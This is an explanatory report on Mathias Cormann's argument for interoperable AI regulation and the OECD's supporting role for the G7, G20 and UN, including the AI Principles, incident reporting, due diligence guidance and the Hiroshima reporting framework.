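# Mathias Cormann on interoperable AI rules and the OECD's role alongside the UN, G7 and G20

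## Who Cormann is and which bodies share the work on AI rules

Dozens of governments now write their own rules for artificial intelligence (AI), and developers often offer the same system in many of those countries. There is no world regulator for AI, so several international bodies share the work of helping the rules fit together. One of them is the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries whose staff compare national policies and help draft common standards. Its Secretary-General, Mathias Cormann, argues that countries should keep their own AI rules but make them work together, with the OECD supplying shared definitions, data and reporting tools.

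In a report to its governing Council, the OECD (2024) counted 1,020 AI policy initiatives in 70 jurisdictions as of January 2024. By June 2026 the count had more than doubled to over 2,200, from more than 88 jurisdictions and organisations, according to the OECD Secretariat's submission to the UN Global Dialogue, a new UN meeting on AI governance. Both totals include national strategies and programmes, not just laws.

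### Cormann's office and its limits

Cormann was born in Belgium and came to the OECD from Australian politics. He was Australia's finance minister from 2013 to 2020, the longest anyone has held the post, according to AP's *Mathias Cormann chosen as OECD head despite climate concerns*. OECD members picked him in 2021 over objections to his record on climate policy. The OECD Council later renewed his mandate by consensus for a second and final five-year term, which began on 1 June 2026 and runs to 2031 (OECD, 2025).

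The OECD's founding treaty, the *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960), sets out the Secretary-General's powers. He chairs the Council when it meets at the level of ambassadors, may put proposals to the Council or any other OECD body, and appoints the staff. Neither he nor the staff may take instructions from any government. This gives him real influence over what the OECD studies and which proposals its members consider.

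Cormann has no vote on the OECD Council. Each member country has one, and a member country chairs the Council when ministers attend. The Council also approves the staffing plans and yearly budget, and this approval empowers the Secretary-General to commit money, according to the OECD's financial statements. Cormann can urge governments to align their AI rules and can direct staff to build tools to help them do so, but he cannot make any government use those tools.

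Of everything that carries the OECD's name, only an act of the Council commits the member governments. A speech by Cormann gives his own position, and a staff paper gives the Secretariat's analysis. Much of the detailed case for aligning AI rules appears in staff papers.

### How member governments decide

The Council has one representative from each of the OECD's 38 member countries and one from the European Union, which is not a member. The EU's status causes some confusion in the OECD's membership figures for AI. According to the OECD, more than 300 committees and other specialist bodies work below the Council, and a Secretariat of more than 3,500 people supports them.

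The Council acts by mutual agreement. A government that dislikes a measure can block it, or can abstain and let it apply to the other members. The treaty provides for two main kinds of act, Decisions and Recommendations. Decisions bind every member that did not abstain, once each has completed its own constitutional procedures. Recommendations have no legal force, so a government that ignores one faces no fine or court case. The OECD describes them as political commitments that governments are expected to do their best to carry out.

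All the OECD's central work on AI rests on its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which was drafted by the usual route. According to the recommendation's background notes, the committee responsible for digital policy agreed in May 2018 to form an expert group. More than 50 people from government, business, trade unions, civil society and universities took part, and the group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the group's output into a draft, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the text in March 2019. Ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019, two years before Cormann arrived. The only task the recommendation gives the Secretary-General by name is to help disseminate it, while the committee is responsible for follow-up.

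Because the OECD works by consensus, it may have nothing to announce when governments disagree. Its annual ministerial meeting in June 2026 ended without a ministerial statement for the second year running, according to the photo agency ImageLink Global.

### The G7, the G20 and the UN

Three other bodies share the work on AI rules. The G7 is a yearly forum of seven large industrialised democracies. The G20 is a wider forum that includes China, India, Brazil and other major economies. The United Nations includes nearly every state.

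| Body | Members | Permanent staff | Power to bind governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 38 countries; the EU takes part | More than 3,500 | Decisions bind members that do not abstain; recommendations bind nobody |
| G7 | 7 countries; the EU takes part | None | None: leaders make political commitments |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | None | None: leaders make political commitments |
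| UN | 193 countries | A Secretariat of tens of thousands | Security Council decisions bind; General Assembly resolutions on AI do not |

The G7 and the G20 have political influence but almost no administrative structure. The G7 has no legal existence or permanent secretariat, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025). The country holding the presidency, which rotates every year, hosts the summit, organises the meetings and pays for the work. France held the presidency in 2026 and planned almost 60 working groups across seven ministerial tracks. The United States follows in 2027.

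The G20 also has no permanent staff, though the G20 says its members produce about 85% of world output. Each host sets up a temporary secretariat for its term, according to the GPFI, the G20's partnership on financial inclusion.

The G7 presidency passes to a new host each year, and priorities can change with it. Tracking how companies in every member country manage the risks of advanced AI means writing the questions, following up on replies and keeping the data comparable over time. A body with permanent staff can continue this work from one presidency to the next. The Hiroshima Process, the G7's work on advanced AI that began under Japan in 2023, depends on the OECD for this continuity. In *G7 France*, a publication for the June 2026 summit in Évian, Cormann described the same division of labour, with the G7 providing political direction and the OECD supporting it with analysis.

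The G20 also gets continuity from its "troika", in which the previous, current and next hosts work together. Kirton (2026) reports that Victor Cha, John Hamre and John Ikenberry have proposed a troika and a permanent secretariat for the G7. If governments adopted the proposal, the G7 would need the OECD somewhat less.

But the troika's influence depends on the host's willingness to use it. South Africa held the G20 presidency in 2025 and the United Kingdom takes over in 2027, so both are in the troika with the United States in 2026. The United States nonetheless did not invite South Africa to the leaders' summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (Daily Maverick, 2026). The presidency also sets the terms on which outside organisations support it. *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit* (Fitzgerald and Massoud, 2026)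 reports that the United States did not invite the heads of those bodies and other international organisations.

### The OECD AI Principles

The 2019 recommendation contains the OECD AI Principles, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It has two sections of five parts each.

The first half sets out values for everyone who builds, deploys or operates AI:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
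- respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

Some of these include fairly concrete duties. Under accountability, for example, organisations should be able to trace the datasets and decisions behind a system so they can answer questions about its outputs. Under transparency, people harmed by a system should get enough information to challenge the result.

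The second half is for governments. It recommends that they:

- invest in AI research and development
- foster an inclusive ecosystem of data, computing power and shared knowledge
- shape an "interoperable governance and policy environment"
- build people's skills and prepare for changes in the labour market
- co-operate internationally

The text also defines its terms, and the definitions are probably more widely used than the values. It defines an AI system, in outline, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can affect a physical or virtual environment. The Council updated this wording in November 2023, partly to make clear that it covers generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

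A broader revision followed in May 2024. It added language on misinformation, misuse, and the ability to override or shut down a system that behaves badly. It also added "interoperable" to the heading of the third recommendation to governments, which had previously referred only to an enabling policy environment. Under the revised text, governments should co-operate across jurisdictions towards interoperable governance, though only "as appropriate".

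Countries outside the OECD can sign up too. Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* (2019) reported 42 signatories in May 2019, 36 of them OECD members. They included the United States but not China. By December 2023 there were 46 signatories: the 38 current members plus Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025.

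Sources differ on the current number of adherents. The OECD's web page *OECD AI Principles overview* gives 47, which fits the 46 plus Saudi Arabia. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) counts Saudi Arabia among ten adherents from outside the OECD, which would make 48 with the OECD's 38 members. The difference may be that only one count includes the EU.

The use of the OECD's updated definition of an AI system in binding law is better evidence of the Principles' influence than the number of national AI strategies. According to the OECD's 2024 report to its Council, the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both adopted the definition, so wording from a non-binding recommendation helps determine what those texts cover. The report also found that 41 of the 46 adherents had a national AI strategy and that most strategies overlapped with the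 Principles. This is weak evidence because governments supplied the information themselves and many would have written a strategy anyway.

### The merger with GPAI

Joining the OECD is slow because the existing members must agree unanimously to invite a country, which must then join the treaty. Dumitrescu (2026) reported in *România ar putea deveni membră OCDE până la sfârșitul anului 2026* that Romania already adheres to the AI Principles but was still waiting for membership at the end of November 2026. The OECD needs a quicker way to bring countries in if it wants its AI definitions used worldwide.

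The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) began in June 2020 as a separate initiative that the OECD hosted. In July 2024, at a summit in New Delhi, its members and the OECD merged it with the OECD's own AI work. Countries outside the OECD take part on equal terms, and more than 500 experts contribute to its studies.

The merged partnership started with 44 countries, the figure Cormann gave in a speech in Belgrade in December 2024. Malta and Saudi Arabia brought the total to 46 in February 2026. The EU also participates but is not counted in these totals, although OECD texts vary in how they treat it. The original 44 were the 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore, and the Secretariat's 2026 submission to the UN gives the current membership as 46 countries "and the European Union".

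GPAI's 46 members are not the same as the 46 countries that had adhered to the Principles by December 2023. India, Senegal and Serbia belong to GPAI but had not adhered by then, while Egypt, Peru, Romania and Ukraine had adhered but do not belong to GPAI. China is in neither group.

### Interoperability, harmonisation and mutual recognition

In the Belgrade speech, Cormann said the Principles "are designed to help facilitate global AI policy interoperability". The recommendation does not define interoperability, and people often use the word loosely for any kind of international alignment. In this report, regulatory interoperability means that different countries' AI rules share enough terms and procedures that work done to comply with one can be used for another. Governments have to do more to achieve harmonisation, where the rules are the same everywhere, or mutual recognition, where each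 country accepts the other's approvals.

For example, a company that sells software for screening job applications might want to operate in two countries that both require a risk assessment before the product goes on sale.

If the two countries harmonise, they enact identical requirements, and the company has only one rulebook to learn. The EU's AI Act does this among EU member states. With mutual recognition, the rulebooks can differ, but once the first country approves the software, the second admits it without a fresh review. With interoperability, each country keeps its own rules and makes its own decision. The two share a definition of an AI system, a description of the stages in its life, and perhaps a form for reporting incidents. The company can reuse most of its first risk assessment in the second country, but it still has to file there, and the regulator may ask for an extra test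 and may still refuse approval.

So interoperability saves the company less than full harmonisation would, and it doesn't resolve conflicts over what the rules allow. If one country bans such software and the other allows it, a common vocabulary only makes the disagreement clearer. Interoperability's appeal is political, because it doesn't require governments to give up rules they chose, as harmonisation does, or to trust a foreign regulator's judgement, as mutual recognition does. This makes it more achievable for the OECD, whose main instrument on AI is a recommendation that no government has to follow.

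## Cormann's case against fragmented AI rules, and how interoperability is meant to work

Cormann has usually argued for interoperability in a sentence or two of a longer speech, and has left the economic detail to his staff.

### What Cormann has said since 2021

Soon after he took office, Cormann joined a panel hosted by the US National Security Commission on AI, a body that advised Congress and the president. According to NATO's transcript, he called on "likeminded, market-based democracies" to coordinate their policies on new technologies. The setting probably influenced his wording, since the panellists from NATO and the EU talked at length about competing with China. He also said that standards "mean very little if they're not operationalised or implemented", and that comparing countries' policies encourages a race to the top.

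Later in 2021 he spoke at a ministerial side event on the OECD AI Principles. He left regulation to his colleagues and talked about data on research, skills and investment, according to the OECD's session summary (OECD, 2021). Other speakers raised interoperability. South Korea's vice minister Cho asked how to make national legal frameworks for AI work together. Roberto Viola, who ran the European Commission's digital department, said interoperability was essential because nobody could advance in AI alone.

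By December 2024 Cormann was addressing a wider group than the democracies. In his Belgrade speech, which the OECD published, he told GPAI's members that countries should manage AI's risks "ideally in a globally well-coordinated and coherent way". He promised an index for comparing countries and a common framework for reporting incidents, but he did not describe the consequences of poor coordination.

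He came closest to doing so in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, at India's AI summit. In his keynote he said the OECD helps governments write "pro-innovation, pro-adoption, and pro-safety" policies, according to the automatic transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* (2026). He went further on a panel the same day, saying that national priorities vary widely, which brings risks of fragmentation and compliance costs, and that the OECD tries to reduce them through shared principles and evidence. He gives no figure for those costs in the session's transcript, Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). He also said that "occasionally we should slow down", and even pause to test and audit systems, which fits poorly with a purely pro-business reading of his position.

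He has added little to the argument since. When he opened the OECD's ministerial meeting in June 2026, he listed AI governance among the priorities for his second term, but the fracturing he warned about was in the trading system (OECD, 2026). The OECD also scheduled him to open a side event on practical tools for "trusted and interoperable approaches to AI" (OECD, 2026). In September he urged Europe to support AI adoption quickly to raise productivity, wages and living standards (Euronews, *Europe cannot afford to miss AI transformation, with fiscal dividend within reach*, 2026). That argument for using AI doesn't depend on whether countries' rules match.

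In *Jerry Sheehan's speech at AI Standards Hub Global Summit*, Sheehan (2025), who heads the OECD's science and technology directorate under Cormann, said the OECD wants countries' legal frameworks to be compatible so that AI systems can operate across borders, but does not aim for full harmonisation. Sheehan explained that members will naturally regulate AI differently because they differ in their history, economic priorities and use of AI.

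### The economic argument and its evidence

The Secretariat set out the costs of fragmentation in its 2026 submission to the UN Global Dialogue. The OECD's web page for the submission carries a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the OECD or its members.

The argument starts from three ways in which countries' AI rules can differ. If two countries define AI differently, a company has to work out twice whether the law covers its product. If they classify risk differently, the same product may need extensive checks in one country and none in the other. If they require different reports, the company has to write up the same facts twice.

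According to the OECD submission, these mismatches can have four effects:

- Developers and users of AI pay more to comply.
- Companies find it harder to deploy a system across borders.
- Efforts to reduce risk become less effective.
- Useful applications spread more slowly, especially among small firms and public bodies.

The claim about risk is the least obvious, and the submission gives no mechanism for it. An OECD paper on cybersecurity rules suggests one. Firms have limited money and expertise, so compliance work that doesn't reduce risk leaves less of both for security. The same could happen with AI if safety staff spend their time reformatting documents.

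The submission states that fragmentation "can" or "may" cause the four effects, but it includes no measurements of them and no cost figures. Sheehan also warned of significant compliance costs without giving a figure.

The nearest evidence is indirect. Digital Watch's *OECD calls for smarter regulation to boost competitiveness and innovation* reports that more than three-quarters of business organisations in an OECD survey said full compliance with regulation was too costly. But the survey covered opinions about regulation in general, and a business lobby can find one country's rules too expensive even when they match other countries' rules. Tech Policy Press' *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability* cites counts of more than 600 voluntary AI governance programmes and over 1,400 AI-related standards, but any one company can ignore most of them.

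Governments have regulated cybersecurity for longer than AI. Overlapping duties in that field may hurt small firms most, according to Digital Watch's *OECD warns on cybersecurity regulation fragmentation*. But the OECD is still offering to "deepen the evidence base on impacts and costs of fragmentation" there, so better numbers for AI probably don't exist.

The only measurement related to the claim about slow adoption comes from Sheehan, who said that just 8% of firms in the OECD area used AI in 2023, and that much of this use was in large firms and the technology sector. This fits the Secretariat's account, but it also fits several others, since small firms have less money, less data and fewer specialists, and many of them never sell abroad.

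Complying with two different rulebooks almost certainly costs more than complying with one, so the direction of the first two effects is fairly clear, but their size is unknown. The effects on safety and adoption are plausible hypotheses. This uncertainty matters for the OECD's case because a government that gives up its preferred definition or risk category will want to know what it gets in return.

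### What the OECD's tools do and where they stop

**The definition of an AI system** is the tool with the clearest legal effect. Besides the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention, Sheehan named the US National AI Initiative Act among the texts it has influenced. Cormann told the Delhi panel that the definition had also shaped US executive orders.

These laws word the definition differently, though. The US Act became law in early 2021 and follows the OECD's original 2019 text, which refers to "human-defined objectives". The OECD dropped that phrase in 2023, and the EU's Act refers to "explicit or implicit objectives" instead. Most commercial products fall under both versions, but the difference could matter for a system whose objectives emerge from its training data without anyone specifying them. A definition also determines only whether a law applies, not what it requires.

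Governments and standards bodies have published many frameworks for managing AI risk. The OECD's *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management*, a 2023 working paper, compared leading ones and found that they all follow a similar, and sometimes functionally equivalent, process. In outline, an organisation defines what the system is for and whom it affects, assesses and treats the risks, and governs the whole process through policies, monitoring and records.

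This finding supports interoperability because it suggests that a company can do most of the work once and relabel it. But it weakens the argument about cost. If the underlying processes already match, fragmentation adds less risk-management work than the Secretariat's language might suggest, and most of the extra expense comes from legal triggers, forms and filing. The comparison covers only written procedures, so it doesn't show whether a regulator in one country would accept a file prepared for another.

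In February 2025 the OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system leads to harm. Sheehan said that all GPAI countries had approved it and that it would promote consistency as laws such as the EU's AI Act make some reporting mandatory. If countries collect the same facts about each incident, regulators can learn from one another's cases.

Cormann suggested in Delhi that the framework could eventually grow into an international incident response centre. It would coordinate alerts between governments and AI laboratories, and companies that reported in good faith would not face legal or commercial penalties. The OECD could design such a centre, but the idea depends on governments providing that protection, because the OECD can't grant immunity from national law.

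The OECD's best-known incident figures come from a different tool, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to document cases. Cormann said in his keynote that media-reported incidents and hazards rose from an average of 92 a month in 2022 to 324 in 2025. Hazards are events that could plausibly have led to harm, so the total includes cases in which nobody was hurt.

The count roughly tripled, but that doesn't mean AI became three times as dangerous. Many more people were using AI in 2025, so harm per use may have fallen. Journalists also paid far more attention to AI after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. And a media count misses harms that never reach the news. For example, job applicants wrongly rejected by software will seldom find out.

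The size of the increase also depends on the category chosen. In Belgrade, Cormann cited a 53-fold increase since late 2022 in media-reported incidents and hazards involving generative AI. That increase is so much larger presumably because hardly anyone was using generative AI at the start. The monitor is much more useful for finding cases to study than for measuring a trend in harm.

**The due diligence guidance.** Companies are the audience for the *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which came out at the Delhi summit. It is voluntary and has six steps, according to the OECD's summary:

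1. Build responsible conduct into policies and management systems.
2. Identify and assess actual and potential harms.
3. Stop, prevent and reduce them.
4. Track the results.
5. Communicate what the company has done.
6. Provide or cooperate in remedies where appropriate.

Each step opens with a table of related provisions in other frameworks, and these tables are the part that serves interoperability. Beside the first step, the OECD lists Article 34 of South Korea's AI Basic Act and the "Govern" function of the risk framework from the US standards institute NIST, so a compliance team can see where to look in each text. But the tables don't show that following the OECD's step satisfies the Korean article.

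The OECD also planned to launch an online tool in mid-2026 for comparing national frameworks with the guidance, according to AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026). AusNCP is the Australian office that promotes the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies and handles complaints under them.

In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch, an international network of civil society groups, welcomed the guidance's emphasis on consulting affected people but criticised it for not listing AI's many possible harms to human rights, workers and the environment. The network also said the guidance only implies where other laws and standards fall short and should have stated this explicitly.

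The OECD released its AI Index on 19 February 2026, the day before Cormann's keynote. He said it helps policymakers assess their progress in implementing the OECD's AI recommendation. In Belgrade he had described plans for it to cover patents, investment, computing infrastructure and skills. Such an index may push a lagging government to act, which is the race to the top he described in 2021. But it is a poor test of interoperability, because two countries could both score well while requiring quite different paperwork from the same company.

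### An example: selling a hiring tool in the EU and South Korea

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. The EU's general AI law, the AI Act, classes recruitment software as "high-risk". South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, has been in force since January 2026 and includes hiring decisions in its category of "high-impact" AI. The EU's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for recruitment software and similar uses to as late as December 2027.

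The Korean and EU definitions of an AI system both closely resemble the OECD's, so the company can analyse once whether its product is an AI system and use the answer in both places. Much of the technical work carries over as well.

| Task | EU | South Korea | Can the seller reuse its work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manage risks | A continuous process over the system's life | A risk-management plan | Mostly |
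| Provide human oversight | Design the tool so that people can oversee and override it | Ensure that people manage and supervise it | Mostly |
| Keep records | Detailed technical documentation and logs | Documents showing the safety measures taken | Mostly, from the EU to Korea |
| Explain results | Instructions for employers, who may owe applicants an explanation | A plan to explain results and main criteria, as far as technically possible | Partly |
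| Clear the product for sale | Conformity assessment, CE marking and registration | The company's own review of whether the tool is high-impact; it may ask the ministry to confirm | Hardly at all |
| Appoint a local representative | Required of sellers based outside the EU | Required of foreign companies above certain size thresholds | No |

A seller that starts in the EU will have done most of what South Korea requires. One that starts in South Korea will have a useful start on the EU's requirements, but will still need to complete the conformity assessment and write much more detailed documentation. Breaking the rules can also cost far more in the EU, where fines for violations involving high-risk systems reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The maximum fine under the Korean Act is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

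Suppose the software also scores applicants' emotions from video interviews. The EU bans AI that infers emotions in the workplace, except for medical and safety reasons, and the Commission's guidelines extend the ban to recruitment. South Korea's AI Basic Act has no such ban. The shared definition doesn't remove this difference, so the company has to drop the feature in the EU or stay out of that market.

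### Objections to the case

Different frameworks can use the same word for different duties. According to the glossary in the OECD's own guidance, various frameworks use "assess" in similar ways but with slightly different scopes. The assessment might concern how trustworthy a system is, how far the company contributed to a harm, or what risks the company itself faces. A seller that sends a regulator the wrong kind of assessment saves no time. The best reply is that these differences exist anyway, and a published glossary at least lets companies find them before they file. That is more useful to a company with a legal department than to the small firms that the Secretariat especially wants to help.

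The tools are also voluntary, so companies may praise them and change nothing. Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, made a related point on the Delhi panel. According to Digital Watch's transcript, he said even the best standards are only "strong on paper" without an institution able to enforce them. Cormann conceded much of this in his 2021 remark about implementing standards.

But voluntary texts can gain force in two ways. Legislators can copy them into law, as they did with the definition of an AI system. People can also cite them in complaints against multinational companies, as OECD Watch advises civil society groups to do with the new guidance. The guidance is too recent to have a record of success.

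A more political worry is that pressure for compatibility will favour the weaker rule. Companies can argue that a country should loosen its requirements if they are stricter than those elsewhere, and they are unlikely to lobby for other countries to tighten theirs. Consensus drafting could have the same effect, since any member can hold out for softer text. OECD Watch's members pushed for stronger guidance for two years and were disappointed with the result, although that alone doesn't show that a concern for compatibility weakened the text.

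The hiring example suggests a partial reply. Work done for the stricter system carries over to the looser one much better than the reverse, so a company that expects to sell in both has a reason to build for the stricter one first. Interoperability also leaves each government free to refuse a product. Cormann's willingness to slow down or pause shows that he doesn't equate coordination with light rules. The lobbying pressure would remain, though, and a government that values a strict rule would still have to defend it.

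Finally, variety is useful because nobody yet knows the best way to regulate AI, and countries that try different rules can learn from one another's mistakes. The Secretariat partly agrees, and in the UN submission it describes the growth of national initiatives as an opportunity for peer learning. It could fairly add that countries need to compare results to learn from them. If two countries regulate hiring software differently but record incidents in the same way, researchers have some chance of seeing which approach works better.

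That reply is much stronger for reporting forms than for risk categories. A ministry can usually revise a form in a few months if its questions turn out to be wrong. But legislatures write risk categories into statute, so a category that many countries adopted before anyone had tested it would be slow to correct.

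## What the OECD does for G7 and G20 presidencies

The OECD's work for a G7 or G20 presidency tends to follow a cycle. The presidency picks a theme, OECD staff draft papers and tools on it, and ministers endorse the results. When the next country takes over, the OECD keeps the tools running. The Hiroshima Process has been through the whole cycle and has produced a public record of who uses it, which is rare among interoperability tools.

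### From Hiroshima to a reporting framework

Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at the G7's Hiroshima summit in May 2023, as generative AI was spreading quickly. That December, G7 digital ministers adopted guiding principles for everyone involved with advanced AI and a more detailed code of conduct for its developers, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The code is voluntary and lists 11 actions, including reducing risks, reporting publicly and helping people recognise AI-generated content.

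Under Italy's presidency in 2024, the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor use of the voluntary code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer with 20 organisations in ten countries, as Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase* records. The OECD launched the finished Hiroshima reporting framework on 7 February 2025, early in Canada's presidency.

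The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 during France's G7 presidency, in Paris on 28 May, the day before G7 digital ministers met there. It presented the new version again on 2 June at the ministerial side event that Cormann was due to open. Japan helped organise that event, three years after its own presidency, according to the draft agenda, OECD's *Advancing International Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*. In the launch press release (OECD, 2026), Cormann's deputy, Yasushi Masaki, said that sharing practices would help firms of all sizes adopt AI.

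### What organisations report and who checks it

The questionnaire has seven themes:

- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and information security
- transparency about advanced AI systems
- internal governance and handling of incidents
- marking and tracing AI-generated content
- research and investment in safety
- advancing human and global interests

The first version had 39 questions, most of them open-ended, and no page limit. Reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Some organisations described company-wide policies, while others mixed these with details of particular models.

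Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the Secretariat confirms that an organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but it "will not assess or verify the substance" of the answers. On the framework's website, the OECD says that taking part does not certify compliance with the code or count as compliance with any other framework.

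The rules require organisations to attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. The OECD may remove an organisation from its public list for giving false information or acting inconsistently with its report. But the Secretariat doesn't test the answers, so it would probably learn of a false one only from a journalist, a researcher or an insider.

### How many took part

In its submission to the UN Global Dialogue, the Secretariat gives the 2025 total as "25 reports by 9 organisations". The OECD's website lists 25 reports by 25 organisations in nine countries, so the Secretariat almost certainly meant "9 countries".

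| Where the reporting organisations are based | 2025 | 2026, to the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Other countries | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

The increase came from France. No French organisation reported in 2025, and ten did in the year France held the presidency. The ten include RATP, which runs much of the Paris transport network, and several small AI companies. A country holding the presidency can evidently recruit organisations at home, but participation may fall when the presidency passes to another country.

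Sixteen of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had reported again by the end of November 2026, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The other nine, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not, though each had last reported more than a year earlier. The OECD asks for a new report every year and may delist organisations that miss the deadline.

When the OECD launched version 2.0, it named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use it. About 20 of them had submitted reports by the end of November. Mistral AI, France's best-known model developer, had pledged but not reported. The OECD originally asked for reports by 1 September, but its next analysis will include any it receives by 15 January 2027.

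The OECD calls the framework the only global one of its kind, but its reach is limited. The first version was open only to organisations based in OECD or GPAI countries, or in countries that adhere to the OECD AI Principles. This excluded Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Meta was eligible but does not appear in either year. The Hiroshima Process has a "Friends Group" of 57 supportive countries, but most of them do not yet have a reporting company.

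### What the reports contain

The OECD (2025) concluded from the first round that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure. Bogen and colleagues, researchers mostly from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, studied much the same reports and were more cautious. They also surveyed 110 people and interviewed developers, civil society groups and people who had helped design the framework.

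They found most answers high-level and hard to verify. Many organisations didn't separate practices already in use from those they were planning or piloting. Organisations described programmes for attacking their own models to find weaknesses, but rarely gave error rates or test results. Some of the largest developers, which could have given the most detail, instead pointed readers to documents on their own websites.

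The caution is justified, because when a company writes that it tests its models, readers learn that it wants this known, and perhaps how it organises the work, but not whether the tests catch anything. The first round therefore gives a fairly good picture of how companies describe their safety work, but is poor evidence that the work succeeds.

Part of the problem was that many questions asked whether an organisation did something without asking how, so companies tended to reply that they had a policy. Bogen and colleagues recommended mixing structured and open questions and giving developers and users of AI different guidance. Version 2.0 does both. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with written explanations, and organisations answer according to whether they develop models, build applications or deploy AI. The OECD also simplified the form for small firms and added questions about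 AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence.

The first results come from OECD staff writing in their own names. In OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, they analysed the 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September 2026. A second post, OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, gives figures on agents:

- 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy them.
- 20 of those 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks.
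- 16 describe how they cover agents when managing risk over a system's life.
- Only 8 describe assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach, as well as the model itself.

The last figure is the most useful. An agent that can read email and make payments poses risks that tests of the underlying model alone could miss, and most of these organisations did not describe looking for them. Readers would have struggled to get this count from the free-form reports of 2025. However, the percentages cover 31 organisations that volunteered, and ticking a box took them even less effort than writing a vague paragraph.

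### Does it reduce duplicate work?

*Bridging frameworks*, an OECD post by two civil society authors, reports the best available comparison of version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, made the comparison and found that 80% of the questions concern matters that the EU rules also cover. Of those, 58% align strongly or partially with the EU rules, which is a little under half of all the questions.

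A company that has prepared its EU paperwork can reuse much of it for a Hiroshima report. Starting with the Hiroshima report saves less work, because it satisfies no EU requirement, although some of the evidence behind it may be reusable. The report is also voluntary, so filing one adds to a company's workload, though only slightly. It would save work overall only if regulators or customers began accepting it in place of their own forms.

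Companies say they value reporting. In the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Salesforce's Paula Goldman called fragmented regulation the real threat and called for a common framework and language. This is testimony from a company that helped develop version 2.0. It shows that one large business software firm finds reporting worthwhile, perhaps because its customers ask about AI safeguards.

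### France's presidency in 2026

In their declaration of 29 May, G7 (2026) digital ministers commended the OECD's revised reporting framework as a "key multi-stakeholder platform" for making approaches to AI risk more coherent. They also noted "significantly broader" participation by companies. The OECD had launched the new version only the day before, so that judgement must have rested largely on pledges.

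The ministers also used OECD work on AI openness, meaning how freely developers share their models and related materials, and on AI adoption by small firms. An OECD discussion paper set out the benefits of openness, and the ministers issued a text to clarify the terms for different degrees of it. For small firms, the G7 and the OECD jointly developed an online tool that lets a company assess how ready it is to use AI. The tool built on an OECD classification of small firms' AI adoption used in earlier presidencies.

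They also planned to talk with the OECD and an international network of AI measurement experts about making risk assessment frameworks easier to compare. This is the part of the declaration closest to Cormann's argument for interoperability.

When the G7 leaders met in Évian, they instead responded to rapid advances in frontier AI, the most capable models, by asking finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks with financial supervisors and technology companies. They also asked the G7's cyber experts to share more information. Both requests are in the *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* of 17 June, which mentions the OECD only on global economic imbalances. The leaders wanted the OECD and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to monitor how large economies' policies contribute to those imbalances.

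The statement suggests that when leaders see frontier AI as an urgent financial or security problem, they turn first to officials with powers to act. The OECD's reporting framework is too slow for such problems and wasn't designed for emergencies. But the statement is limited evidence, because it was about growth, it was not the only text from Évian, and finance ministries and central banks are the obvious bodies to consult about threats to banks.

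Cormann's own contribution to the summit, *Restoring confidence, strengthening the foundations for resilience and growth*, fits this division. It was mainly about trade, investment and energy shocks, with one paragraph on AI. There he cited an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in G7 countries over the next decade, depending on how fast firms adopt it. Compounded over ten years, that is a gain of about 2% to 14%. He listed the reporting framework and the tool for small firms among the OECD's contributions, but did not mention interoperability or the cost of fragmented rules.

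### The G20 before 2026

The OECD's biggest success in the G20 came early, in June 2019, when G20 ministers meeting in Japan endorsed the G20 AI Principles. They drew these directly from the OECD AI Principles, which OECD ministers had adopted weeks before. The G20 ministers supported the five values and took note of the five recommendations to governments. As a G20 member, China backed values that the OECD had written, although it has never adhered to the OECD's own text.

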